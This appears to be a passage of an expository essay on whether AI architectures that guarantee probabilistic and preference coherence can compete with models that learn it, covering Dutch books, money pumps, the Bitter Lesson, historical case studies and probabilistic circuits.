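# Can AI architectures that guarantee coherence compete with models that learn it?

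## What coherence is and two ways to obtain it

Coherence is consistency among a system's own judgments. The term comes from probability theory and decision theory, and it applies both to the probabilities that a person or machine assigns to statements and to preferences between options. AI systems produce both kinds of judgment. A forecasting model outputs a probability of rain, and a model that ranks draft answers in effect outputs a preference. Engineers can build such a system so that its judgments cannot contradict one another, whatever it learns. They can also leave out that constraint and rely on data and scale to make the judgments roughly consistent, as they do with today's large language models. Whether constrained systems can compete depends partly on what their guarantee covers and partly on how the two kinds of system are compared.

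### Probabilities and the sure loss

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined coherence in the 1930s by treating probabilities as fair prices. If a system assigns probability q to a statement, it should be ready to buy or sell, at price q, a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Its probabilities are incoherent if somebody can combine such tickets into a package on which the system loses whatever happens. The package is called a Dutch book, and the guaranteed loss is called a sure loss.

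If a system prices both "it will rain in Boston tomorrow" and "it will not rain in Boston tomorrow" at 0.6, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each for a total of 1.20. Exactly one of the statements will turn out true, so the two tickets together pay back 1.00, and the system loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. Pricing both at 0.4 also guarantees a loss of 0.20, because the bookmaker can buy both tickets from the system for 0.80 and collect 1.00.

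The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that prices allow a Dutch book if they violate any of the axioms of probability. The axioms require that no probability is negative, that a tautology has probability 1, and that if A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: prices that obey the axioms allow no Dutch book, at least with a finite number of bets.

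Incoherence also comes in degrees. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures it by the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per unit of total stake. In the rain example, the bookmaker can guarantee a profit of 0.2 on total stakes of 2, so the measure is 0.1. This is also the distance to the nearest coherent prices, since each price has to move by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5.

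An incoherent system will not necessarily lose money. It can decline to bet, and a confused opponent could take the losing side of every bet and give it a sure gain. The sure loss is better read as a test showing that the system's numbers cannot all belong to one view of the world. The test can also be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has no idea whether a certain sentence is a logical truth. Confidence of 0.5 looks sensible, but if the sentence is a logical truth, any price below 1 permits a sure loss. No general procedure decides which sentences are logical truths, so no real reasoner can be completely coherent over a rich language. A machine can be coherent only over some limited set of statements.

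### Preferences and the money pump

Preferences are coherent when a single ranking of the options, or a utility function that gives each option a number, reproduces all of them. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual standard is to prefer the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The simplest failure of coherence is a cycle of preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a candidate for an academic job who prefers a full professorship at 5,000 dollars to an associate professorship at 5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at 6,000, because each better title is worth the small cut in pay. But the candidate prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the 1,000-dollar difference in pay matters more than the title. The dean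 first offers the full professorship, then charges 20 dollars to swap it for the assistant post, 20 more to swap that for the associate post, and another 20 to swap back to the full professorship. The candidate prefers each new post to the one before, but ends up with the original post and 60 dollars less. The dean can then repeat the trades. This is called a money pump, and it is the counterpart of the Dutch book.

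A candidate who foresaw all three offers could stop after the first swap and keep the assistant post. Gustafsson accepts this, then rearranges the offers so that the payment comes first. A candidate who follows the cyclic preferences would then pay, even knowing every later step.

Preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison is reasonable. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) gives the example of a robot judged on position, speed and stability, where the preferred state is whichever is better on two of the three. Under this rule, state A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the majority preference of three labelers can also be cyclic, even if each labeler's ranking is perfectly consistent. Developers train language models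 on pooled comparisons of this kind, so the training data may be incoherent.

Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the two definitions have the same form. Probabilities avoid a sure loss if and only if they are consistent with a single probability measure. Spending choices pass the corresponding test, which comes from a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, if and only if they are consistent with a single utility function.

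### Building coherence in, or training for it

A property holds by construction when it holds for every setting of a model's parameters. The standard example is the softmax, the last step in most networks that choose among a fixed list of options. The network computes a raw score for each option. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The outputs are positive and sum to one, even in an untrained network with random weights. A weather model with a softmax over "rain" and "no rain" therefore cannot output 0.6 and 0.6, because those sum to 1.2.

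If two separate outputs replace the softmax, each limited to between 0 and 1 on its own, the model can assign 0.6 to both events. Training will discourage this because exactly one of the two events occurred on every day in the data, and after enough examples the outputs may sum to nearly one. This learned coherence can be very good on ordinary days, but nothing guarantees it on a day unlike any in the training set.

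Preferences provide another simple example. A reward model, which developers use to train language models on human comparisons, typically gives each answer a single number and favors the answer with the higher one. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, because numbers are ordered. A model that reads two answers together and outputs the winner has no such guarantee. It may learn to rank transitively, or it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

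People's preferences are sometimes cyclic, and a single score cannot represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that can represent them to the ordinary score. It reports higher accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward models, than either a purely scalar model or an earlier cyclic one. The paper highlights a gain of 1.23% with the small model Gemma-2B-it as the base, so guaranteeing coherence seems to reduce accuracy here, though not by much. That loss matters when the goal is to predict what people will say when they compare answers, because cycles are part of the data. But cycles are a defect when choosing a course of action, and a model that cannot express them is arguably better for that purpose.

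### Strings and statements

Every guarantee applies to some event space, the set of things to which a model assigns probabilities. The weather model's event space has two outcomes. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their event space is the set of token strings.

Over that space the model is coherent by construction. At each step a softmax gives a distribution over the next token, and the chain rule of probability multiplies the token probabilities together. For three tokens, P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂), where the bar means "given". The products define one distribution over all finite strings. The one technical condition, given in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), is that the model must stop writing with probability one. Otherwise some of the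 probability goes to endless texts.

This guarantee holds for left-to-right models but not for masked language models, such as BERT and T5, which learn to fill gaps using the words on both sides. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) shows why with a counting argument. Consider texts of two tokens over a vocabulary of two. There are four possible texts, and their probabilities sum to one, so three free numbers fix the distribution. A left-to-right model supplies exactly three: one for the first token and one for the second token after each possible first token. A masked model supplies four, because it predicts each position given each value of the other. Since that is one more than the distribution allows, the four can contradict each other, and the surplus grows with the length of the text. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the masked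 model UL2-20B gave different answers 14% of the time on average when the same input was masked in two ways. Young and colleagues note that a next-token model cannot have conflicting conditionals, "no matter how it is trained, or even untrained".

A chatbot's opinions need not be coherent even if its probabilities over strings are, because the probability of a string is not the probability that a statement is true. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Boston tomorrow, and the model gives "yes" probability 0.6 as its next token. In a separate conversation, another user asks whether it will stay dry, and "yes" again gets 0.6. The two probabilities follow different prompts, and the chain rule doesn't constrain how they relate. A coherent distribution over strings can therefore contain both, but treating them as the probabilities of rain and no rain produces the Dutch book from the rain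 example.

A model's elicited probability for a statement is the probability it gives when asked. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes how researchers obtain it, either by having the model write out a number or by reading the probabilities of its answer tokens. The inconsistencies of current models appear in these elicited probabilities, and *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) still finds some in several frontier models. Whether a model's answers are judged coherent also depends on which questions the examiner asks. Answers of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain are coherent as a pair, but they become incoherent if the model also gives 0.7 to "rain and strong wind", which cannot be more likely than rain.

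Better training on text would not necessarily close the gap. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this for an idealized corpus with two writers, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The writers also tend to use different styles, so a model that has learned the corpus perfectly will treat the style of a question as evidence about who is writing. With a modest link between style and writer, it will price the claim at 0.6 after a prompt in one style and at 0.4 after a prompt in the other. A trader who buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.6 keeps 0.2, whether or not the claim is true.

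Dragonevskiy accepts that the model makes no error in using style to predict what comes next, since in that corpus style is evidence of it. But he argues that a user's choice of wording carries no information about whether the claim is true, so simulating the corpus well and holding a stable opinion about the claim are different goals. The theorem covers only the objective of predicting text. Developers can add a training stage that compares answers across wordings, and the proof gives no reason to think that this must fail.

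Another response is to change the event space. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model whose variables are natural-language statements, each true or false, and whose training data separates "someone claimed x" from x itself. The model then assigns probabilities to the statements users care about, but this alone does not make the probabilities coherent, because the network that outputs them learns to approximate a consistent distribution and the approximation can be inaccurate.

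### Coherent and wrong

Coherence concerns how a system's judgments relate to each other, not whether they match the world. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster assigns probability 1 to every statement that follows from this prediction and 0 to every statement that conflicts with it. These forecasts are absurd but perfectly coherent, because no set of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a loss. Similarly, a system can have perfectly coherent preferences while pursuing a terrible goal.

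A forecaster is calibrated if about 90% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 90% turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration does not imply coherence either. Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days, and a model asked about rain in English answers 0.5 every day. Asked in French, it answers 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the rest. It rains on 90% of the days when the French answer is 0.9 and on 10% of the days when it is 0.1, so the answers in both languages are calibrated. Yet every day the model gives the same event two probabilities that differ by 0.4, and a trader who can bet against it at both can collect the difference.

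Predd and colleagues showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate however things turn out, a result that Dragonevskiy extends. Accuracy is scored by adding up the squared differences between each probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 in either weather, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50. The improvement is certain but tiny, and removing the contradiction does not supply the knowledge that would move the forecast to 0.9.

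### Amortized inference

Much of the practical choice between the two kinds of system depends on when the computation happens. Suppose a machine has three possible faults, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that these set off an alarm with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Explicit inference calculates the chance of an alarm by adding up the cases, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.62. This is easy with three faults, but with thousands of interacting parts the number of cases can become enormous. Amortized inference trains a network to output the answer in one pass, so most of the computation happens during training and each new question takes little. However, coherence is no longer guaranteed, because the network estimates the chance of an alarm separately, and its estimate may not equal the sum implied by its own figures for the faults. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe single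 passes through a network as fast but "potentially incoherent".

### Three senses of losing

The claim that built-in coherence loses can mean three things. The narrowest is that a constrained system makes more errors than an unconstrained one when both use the same data and the same number of operations. This meaning is closest to computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that exploit growing computation overtake methods with human knowledge built in.

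A constrained system can also lose because it handles a narrower range of tasks, even if it is as accurate as any rival on the questions it does handle. A softmax over a fixed list of outcomes cannot assign a probability to a statement that is not on the list, whereas a language model will attempt one for any statement a user types. Masked models made a similar trade on a smaller scale, giving up the consistency of left-to-right prediction for the ability to fill in the middle of a text.

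Finally, a system loses on adoption if developers and customers do not use it. Adoption depends on accuracy and range, available software, the hardware companies already own, and what engineers know how to build, so an architecture that few people use may not be inferior. A buyer may also choose a somewhat less accurate system because they need figures that add up.

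## The historical record of structured models against scaled learning

The case against building structure into AI systems rests largely on history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation far outperform those that rely on human knowledge. Sutton does not discuss coherence, but an architecture that enforces the probability axioms also has built-in structure, so it might be expected to lose for the same reason. Whether the argument applies depends on what the losing systems had built in.

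### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts from the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually work as if their computing budget were fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the problem. Sutton accepts that this works at first. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and programs full of human knowledge use it poorly, so their progress levels off. Search, which tries many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program to fit data, keep improving as computation grows. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only general methods for discovering structure, not the structure itself.

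Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

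Sutton chose these fields as prominent examples of the lesson, so we cannot infer from them how often built-in structure has succeeded elsewhere. He also grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but says they conflict in practice because researchers have limited time and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method. A constraint that takes little effort to add and does not stop the model from using more computation would avoid both problems.

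### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is the most useful of these cases here because the systems that deep learning displaced were probabilistic models. In the 1970s, these hidden Markov models had beaten systems that used hand-built knowledge of speech in a competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

A hidden Markov model treats an utterance as a sequence of hidden states, each standing for part of a speech sound. A table gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. For each state, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) gives the probability of the sound in a short slice of audio. To choose a transcript, the recognizer multiplies the probability of the audio given the words by the probability of the words, which comes from a separate language model. If the audio fits "wreck a nice beach" twice as well as "recognize speech", but the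 language model gives "recognize speech" 100 times the probability, the recognizer scores "recognize speech" 50 times higher and chooses it.

In theory, this model is coherent because it has one joint distribution over sounds and words. But well before deep learning arrived, engineers usually gave up that coherence for accuracy. They raised the language model's probability to a power tuned to reduce errors, so the scores used to choose the transcript were no longer the model's own probabilities.

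Deep learning first entered speech recognition as a replacement for one component of existing systems. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how four research groups kept the hidden Markov model but replaced its Gaussian mixtures with a deep network, which took several slices of audio as input and output probabilities over the model's states. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reports that, with 309 hours of training speech, this change reduced the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the recognizer gets wrong) on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

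Hinton and colleagues attribute the weakness of older speech recognition systems to their use of Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian mixture needs a great many parameters to describe points close to the surface of a sphere, while a suitable model needs only a few. They expect speech to have a similarly simple underlying structure, because a small number of changing quantities produce it. On this account, the older systems lost because they made a poor assumption about sound, not because they followed the probability axioms.

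*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023), a survey, describes how researchers then moved from separate acoustic and language models to a single network trained as a whole. These end-to-end networks were less accurate at first. In *Listen, Attend and Spell*, Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015) reported a word error rate of 14.1% on Google voice searches, or 10.3% with a language model, against 8.0% for a hybrid of a neural network and a hidden Markov model. In *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2018) trained on 12,500 hours of speech and reported 5.6% for the end-to-end network against 6.7% for the best conventional system. The two papers used different data, so comparing error rates between them means little.

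Researchers brought back some of the old structure as a training objective. The attention mechanism in these networks can match words to audio in any order, although people speak words in sequence. *Advances in Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) addresses this by adding a second objective, connectionist temporal classification, which considers only left-to-right alignments. The system beat several hybrids on Japanese and Mandarin. Training encourages the network to keep words in order, but the attention mechanism does not guarantee it.

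Attention-based speech recognizers generate a transcript one token at a time, as language models do, so their probabilities for the possible transcripts of a recording are coherent by construction. They dropped the joint model of sounds and words used in earlier systems, so engineers could no longer calculate how probable a recording was, though they rarely needed to.

### Why structure helps early and hurts later

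In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared two simple methods, naive Bayes and logistic regression, to explain why an assumption can help with little data and hurt with a lot. Both methods can filter spam. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, then multiplies the estimates for the words in a message, assuming that words occur independently within each kind of mail. Logistic regression gives each word a weight and adjusts all the weights together to predict spam as well as possible.

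Suppose "free" and "prize" always occur together and are four times as common in spam as in ordinary mail, while "invoice" is eight times as common in ordinary mail. Suppose also that half of all mail is spam. For a message with all three words, the odds of spam are 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, or one to two, because "free" and "prize" amount to one piece of evidence. Naive Bayes counts that evidence twice, gets 4 × 4 × 1/8 = 2, and classifies the message as spam. More examples will improve its estimates of the word frequencies but won't correct this mistake. Logistic regression can learn to give "free" and "prize" each half the weight that naive Bayes does.

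Naive Bayes learns quickly. Ng and Jordan showed that the number of examples it needs to get close to the accuracy it would reach with unlimited data grows with the logarithm of the number of features, which here are words. For logistic regression, the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features. Expanding the vocabulary from a thousand words to a million would roughly double the number of examples naive Bayes needs, but multiply the number logistic regression needs by a thousand. With enough data, however, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, and usually more accurate.

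The two learning curves can therefore cross. Suppose that after m examples naive Bayes has an error rate of (20 + 100/m)% and logistic regression has one of (15 + 600/m)%. After 50 examples, naive Bayes is ahead, with 22% against 27%. After 100, both have 21%. After 1,000, logistic regression is ahead, with 15.6% against 20.1%, and naive Bayes will never get below 20% however much data it has. Ng and Jordan found this pattern on most of the 15 real data sets they tried. Where logistic regression never caught up, the data set was usually small.

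Both methods give probabilities for spam and not spam that sum to one, so coherence over those two outcomes does not explain the difference in their performance. Naive Bayes does worse with unlimited training data because it falsely assumes that words occur independently within each kind of mail. If that assumption were true, no method would do better with unlimited data. The result therefore counts against a coherent architecture only if enforcing coherence also rules out the right answer.

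### Handwritten characters

Structured probabilistic models had one of their best-known successes on Omniglot, a data set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed the three years since they had released the data set along with a model called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). BPL represents a character as a small program for drawing it, which builds pen strokes from reusable pieces, attaches them to each other and adds the random variation of handwriting. It learns from drawings in 30 alphabets which pieces and combinations are common. Given a new character, it searches for programs that could have produced the image.

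In the main test, a person or model sees one image of each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and must pick the one that a new drawing shows. People made errors 4.5% of the time, BPL 3.3%, and a simple convolutional network 13.5%. BPL could also draw new examples of a character, and judges who tried to tell these from people's drawings were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As of 2019, Lake and colleagues knew of no other model that had attempted all five tasks in the challenge, which also include splitting a character into strokes and inventing new characters.

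Neural networks have since overtaken BPL at classification. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) trained an attention network to score how likely two images are to show the same character. The table gives error rates for both approaches on the 20-character test. "Rotations" means the researchers turned each training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted each rotation as a new character, which quadruples the number of classes.

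| System | Trained on 30 alphabets | Trained on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Prototypical network (an earlier neural method) | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Attention network | 2.5% | 21% |
| Attention network, one-to-one matching | 0% | 18.6% |
| Attention network, rotations | 1.75% | 4.9% |
| Attention network, rotations and one-to-one matching | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Without rotations or matching, the results look like Ng and Jordan's crossing curves. BPL is far ahead with five alphabets and slightly behind with thirty, where the gap is about three of the 400 test drawings.

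The attention network is also less coherent than BPL. It scores each pair of images separately, so the 20 scores for one drawing need not sum to one, even though exactly one of the 20 answers is right. The 20 test drawings in each round all show different characters, and Polis and Ilin restored some consistency with a matching algorithm that assigns each character exactly once. This removed all the remaining errors and gave the network its perfect result, but it relied on a fact about the test that a user with a single drawing to identify would not have.

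BPL's answers were not fully coherent either, because the approximations used to answer questions about its coherent underlying distribution could disagree. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) describes a successor that follows BPL's method of inference. A heuristic search keeps the five most promising drawing programs for an image. The classifier then estimates how probable the test image is given the training image, and combines this with an estimate in the opposite direction. With exact inference, Bayes' rule would make both directions rank the candidates identically, so there would be no reason to compute both.

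Feinman and Lake also criticize BPL for assuming that a character's strokes are largely independent, which makes the characters it draws from scratch too simple. Their own model uses neural networks to learn how strokes go together. Its classification error rate was higher than BPL's, at 5.7%, but they judged its invented characters closer to real ones. The model handled four of the five tasks.

By 2022, recent methods were almost perfect at the original classification task, so *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) offered a harder replacement. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) still reported limited success at classifying and drawing with the same model. BPL was therefore less accurate than its rivals at the task most researchers measured, but for years it could do more with one model. It could do so because its joint distribution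 supports several kinds of inference, though only about handwritten characters.

### Does coherence count as built-in knowledge?

Sutton's essay gives some reason to think that its argument against built-in structure also applies to coherence. He lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things designers should stop building in. Symmetries are exact mathematical properties, so coherence is not exempt just because it is mathematical.

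The axioms also cannot be applied until someone supplies an event space and the logical relations within it. For example, a company cannot be more likely to file for Chapter 11 than to go bankrupt, but a system can enforce this only if it already knows that a Chapter 11 filing is a kind of bankruptcy. Relations of this kind, across everything users might type, make up a large part of what there is to know about the world, and writing them in by hand is the sort of project Sutton warns against.

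Designers often add further assumptions to make the calculations feasible. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2024), in *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models*, note that designers of early graphical models prioritized manageable inference, so the models could not fit complex distributions. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025), which advocates structured models, still describes learning a model's structure and parameters together as an open challenge. Until researchers solve it, people will have to supply much of the structure.

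The opposing case starts from the fact that the axioms of probability hold in every possible world, whereas a symmetry built into a model can be false. A network that treats rotated characters as identical will confuse 6 with 9, and the Omniglot researchers who counted rotated characters as new ones assumed that this symmetry fails. Predd and colleagues' theorem about accuracy implies that requiring coherence over a fixed set of statements never rules out the most accurate answer, whereas the false independence assumption in naive Bayes can.

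The axioms are also compatible with almost any belief about the world. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, and that in a Bayesian analysis these assumptions are in the prior, the probabilities held before seeing any data. Two systems that obey the axioms can learn completely different things if they start from different priors. On this view, the knowledge that Sutton objects to is in the prior, and the axioms only govern how it combines with evidence.

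Sutton's preferred methods work partly by making judgments agree. When a chess program searches, it replaces its initial estimate of a position's value with the value of the best line of play it can find. When a Go program learns from self-play, training moves its estimate for each position toward what happened later in the game. Both use computation to remove inconsistencies, so pursuing consistency can be a general method. But this supports learned coherence at least as much as guaranteed coherence, since neither procedure has to remove every inconsistency.

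Both cases seem right about different parts of a coherent system. The axioms are general, but the list of statements, the relations among them and the shortcuts that make inference feasible are often specific to a domain. The bitter lesson applies to these domain-specific parts.

The structure that survived mostly fits this division. Nearly every current language model uses both a softmax, which can represent any set of positive probabilities over its options, and the chain rule, which can represent any distribution over strings. As with Young and colleagues' two-token texts, the chain rule has exactly as many free numbers as an unrestricted distribution. By contrast, assuming that 20 yes-or-no features are fully independent leaves only 20 free numbers out of 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575. Explicit search, which Sutton treats as a general method, survived in chess and Go.

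Convolution does restrict what a network can learn, because it makes the network apply the same detectors everywhere in an image. In 2019 Sutton still counted it among the few notions that modern vision networks used. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested transformers with much less built-in knowledge of images. They trailed convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million. Convolution, like naive Bayes, helped most when data were limited.

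Built-in structure does not always disappear once general models arrive. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialized ones, and found that several fields had tried language-style models and then added structure back. Protein researchers added tokens that describe a protein's three-dimensional shape, and chemists reattached tools that work on molecular graphs. In forecasting, removing the language model from three well-known systems maintained or improved their accuracy. Rezaee concludes that specialization has moved to other parts of the system. One limitation is that he screened the papers alone. Many of the additions also supply information without guaranteeing anything, so the review is better evidence that structure is useful than that guarantees are.

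### Unequal comparisons

None of these comparisons isolated the effect of structure. Hinton and colleagues recall that researchers had tried neural networks for speech two decades earlier, but the hardware and training methods of the time could not handle deep networks and large amounts of data. A comparison made then would have favored the structured model. The Gaussian systems had also benefited from extensive research, and the deep networks that beat them were trained on labels that a Gaussian system had produced. On Omniglot, BPL learned from recordings of pen movements, while most competing models were trained only on the finished images.

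Researchers also did not choose the displaced systems mainly for their coherence. Hidden Markov models became practical because an efficient algorithm could train them on real speech. Lake and colleagues designed BPL to learn new concepts from as few examples as people do. The benchmarks counted wrong words and characters, so they would not have penalized a recognizer for incoherent probabilities, even if they were incoherent on every test item. The record therefore provides evidence about accuracy and adoption, but almost none about how useful a guarantee of coherence is when contradictions cause serious harm. To measure how much the guarantee reduces performance, researchers would have to train two models on the same data with the same amount of computation, differing only in whether the architecture enforces coherence.

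## The cost of exact inference, and probabilistic circuits against transformers

A similar comparison is between transformers and probabilistic circuits, networks of sums and products arranged so that exact inference takes time proportional to their size. In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models of both kinds and traced the circuits' larger errors to two features of their design. Circuits have these features because, without them, keeping a large set of judgments consistent can take an enormous amount of calculation.

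### Why full coherence is expensive

One way to check whether the probabilities given to a set of statements are coherent is to list the possible worlds, meaning every combination of true and false that logic allows for those statements. The probabilities are coherent if you can spread a total weight of 1 over the worlds so that each statement's probability equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Two unrelated statements have four possible worlds, so the check is easy. Thirty statements can have about a billion, and 300 can have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

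Cleverer methods avoid the full list, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is hard even when the system has no uncertainty. If the system assigns probability 1 to each of several hundred complicated statements, those probabilities are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together. Deciding that is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved to be NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to verify, though, because n statements never need more than n + 1 worlds with positive weight.

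This worst-case result implies that any fast method will probably fail on some sets of statements, but it does not show how common those sets are. Programs for the satisfiability problem routinely solve very large cases from chip design, because those cases have regularities that the programs can exploit. The statements in a medical record or a financial forecast may or may not be as manageable.

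The result also applies to both kinds of system. A transformer that answers each question in one pass does not get around the result, because it outputs numbers without checking them against each other. A coherent system can avoid the check by computing every answer from a single probability distribution, but the difficulty then lies in computing the answers.

### Checking small groups

Checking statements in small groups takes much less computation. Dragonevskiy notes that for any fixed group size, the work grows only polynomially with the number of statements. A thousand statements contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and each group of three has at most eight possible worlds. A computer can check that many, and it can skip groups whose members are unrelated.

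A set of probabilities can be incoherent even when every small subset of it is coherent. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla will each vote yes or no, and a system assigns probability 0.9 to each of three statements: Ann and Ben will vote differently, Ben and Carla will vote differently, and Ann and Carla will vote differently. Any two of these probabilities are coherent together. But at least two of the three people must vote the same way, so at most two of the statements can be true. If a ticket on a statement pays 1.00 when the statement is true, a bookmaker can sell the system all three tickets for 2.70 and will never pay back more than 2.00.

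Checking groups of three would catch this, but it would miss a similar contradiction in a larger circle of voters. For example, 101 people could sit in a circle, with probability 0.995 assigned to each statement that two neighbors will vote differently. Any 100 of these statements can be true or false in any combination, so every group of up to 100 passes. The 101 statements cannot all be true, because votes cannot alternate all the way around a circle with an odd number of people. The tickets cost 100.495 in total and pay back at most 100. The guaranteed profit is about 0.005 per unit staked, compared with 0.23 for the three voters, so in this family of examples the contradictions that are harder to find are also less costly.

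Dragonevskiy's extension of the theorem by Predd and colleagues shows that moving a set of probabilities to the nearest set that passes the small-group checks still guarantees a lower squared error, even if larger contradictions remain. This is why some of the training methods covered later rely on small groups of related bets.

### Computing answers from one distribution

Before deep learning, the main way to represent a single distribution over many variables was a graphical model, which records how each variable depends directly on a few others. Peharz (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that these models are often easy to write down but take a great deal of computation to use. Computing the probability of one variable means summing over all combinations of the others, and in general this is NP-hard. Dan Roth showed in 1996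 that even approximating these probabilities is intractable in the worst case.

The amount of computation exact inference needs depends on how the variables are connected. If 100 yes-or-no variables form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before, a program can sum them out one at a time in about 100 small steps. If every variable depends on all the earlier ones, there may be no better method than going through all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from a simple tree, and the computation needed for exact inference grows exponentially with it.

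Language models are an example of the second case, since each token depends on every earlier one. Their distribution over strings is coherent, but they can compute only some of its probabilities quickly. A model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have to add up about 6.4 quintillion cases, one for each possible combination of the first four tokens, to find the exact probability that the fifth token of a text is "rain". Researchers would instead sample texts and count how often "rain" comes fifth, and such estimates can contradict each other, as the approximations in Bayesian Program Learning could.

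Peharz gives a medical example of why someone might want the exact answer. A model relates blood flow in the brain to 20 measurements from electrodes on the scalp, and for one patient two sensors have failed. Exact inference averages over the values the missing sensors might have shown, weighted by their probability given the other 18. One joint distribution covers all of the roughly one million possible patterns of missing sensors consistently. A network trained to predict blood flow from all 20 measurements provides no way to do this averaging, and even if it is trained on incomplete data, its answers for different patterns might be inconsistent.

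### How circuits make inference exact

Suppose the weather in a town has two equally likely types, stormy and settled. Let A be rain and B be strong wind. On stormy days rain has probability 0.9 and strong wind 0.8, and on settled days the figures are 0.2 and 0.3. Within each type, rain and wind are independent. The circuit therefore has one product for each type, which multiplies a probability for rain by a probability for wind, and one sum, which averages the two products:

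- P(A and B) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39
- P(A and not B) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.16

The probability of rain is the sum of these, 0.55. The circuit can also compute it in a single pass by replacing both wind probabilities with 1: 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.55. The two methods agree whatever numbers the circuit has learned. A conditional probability takes two passes and a division. For example, the chance of strong wind given rain is 0.39 / 0.55, or about 0.71.

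The shortcut works because the two inputs to each product concern different variables, one rain and the other wind. This property, called decomposability, lets a sum over wind act only on the wind input, where the probabilities add up to 1. If both inputs concerned wind, the shortcut would fail. For example, if one input gave wind a probability of 0.8 and the other gave it 0.3, the correct total would be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, but replacing every input with 1 would give 1.

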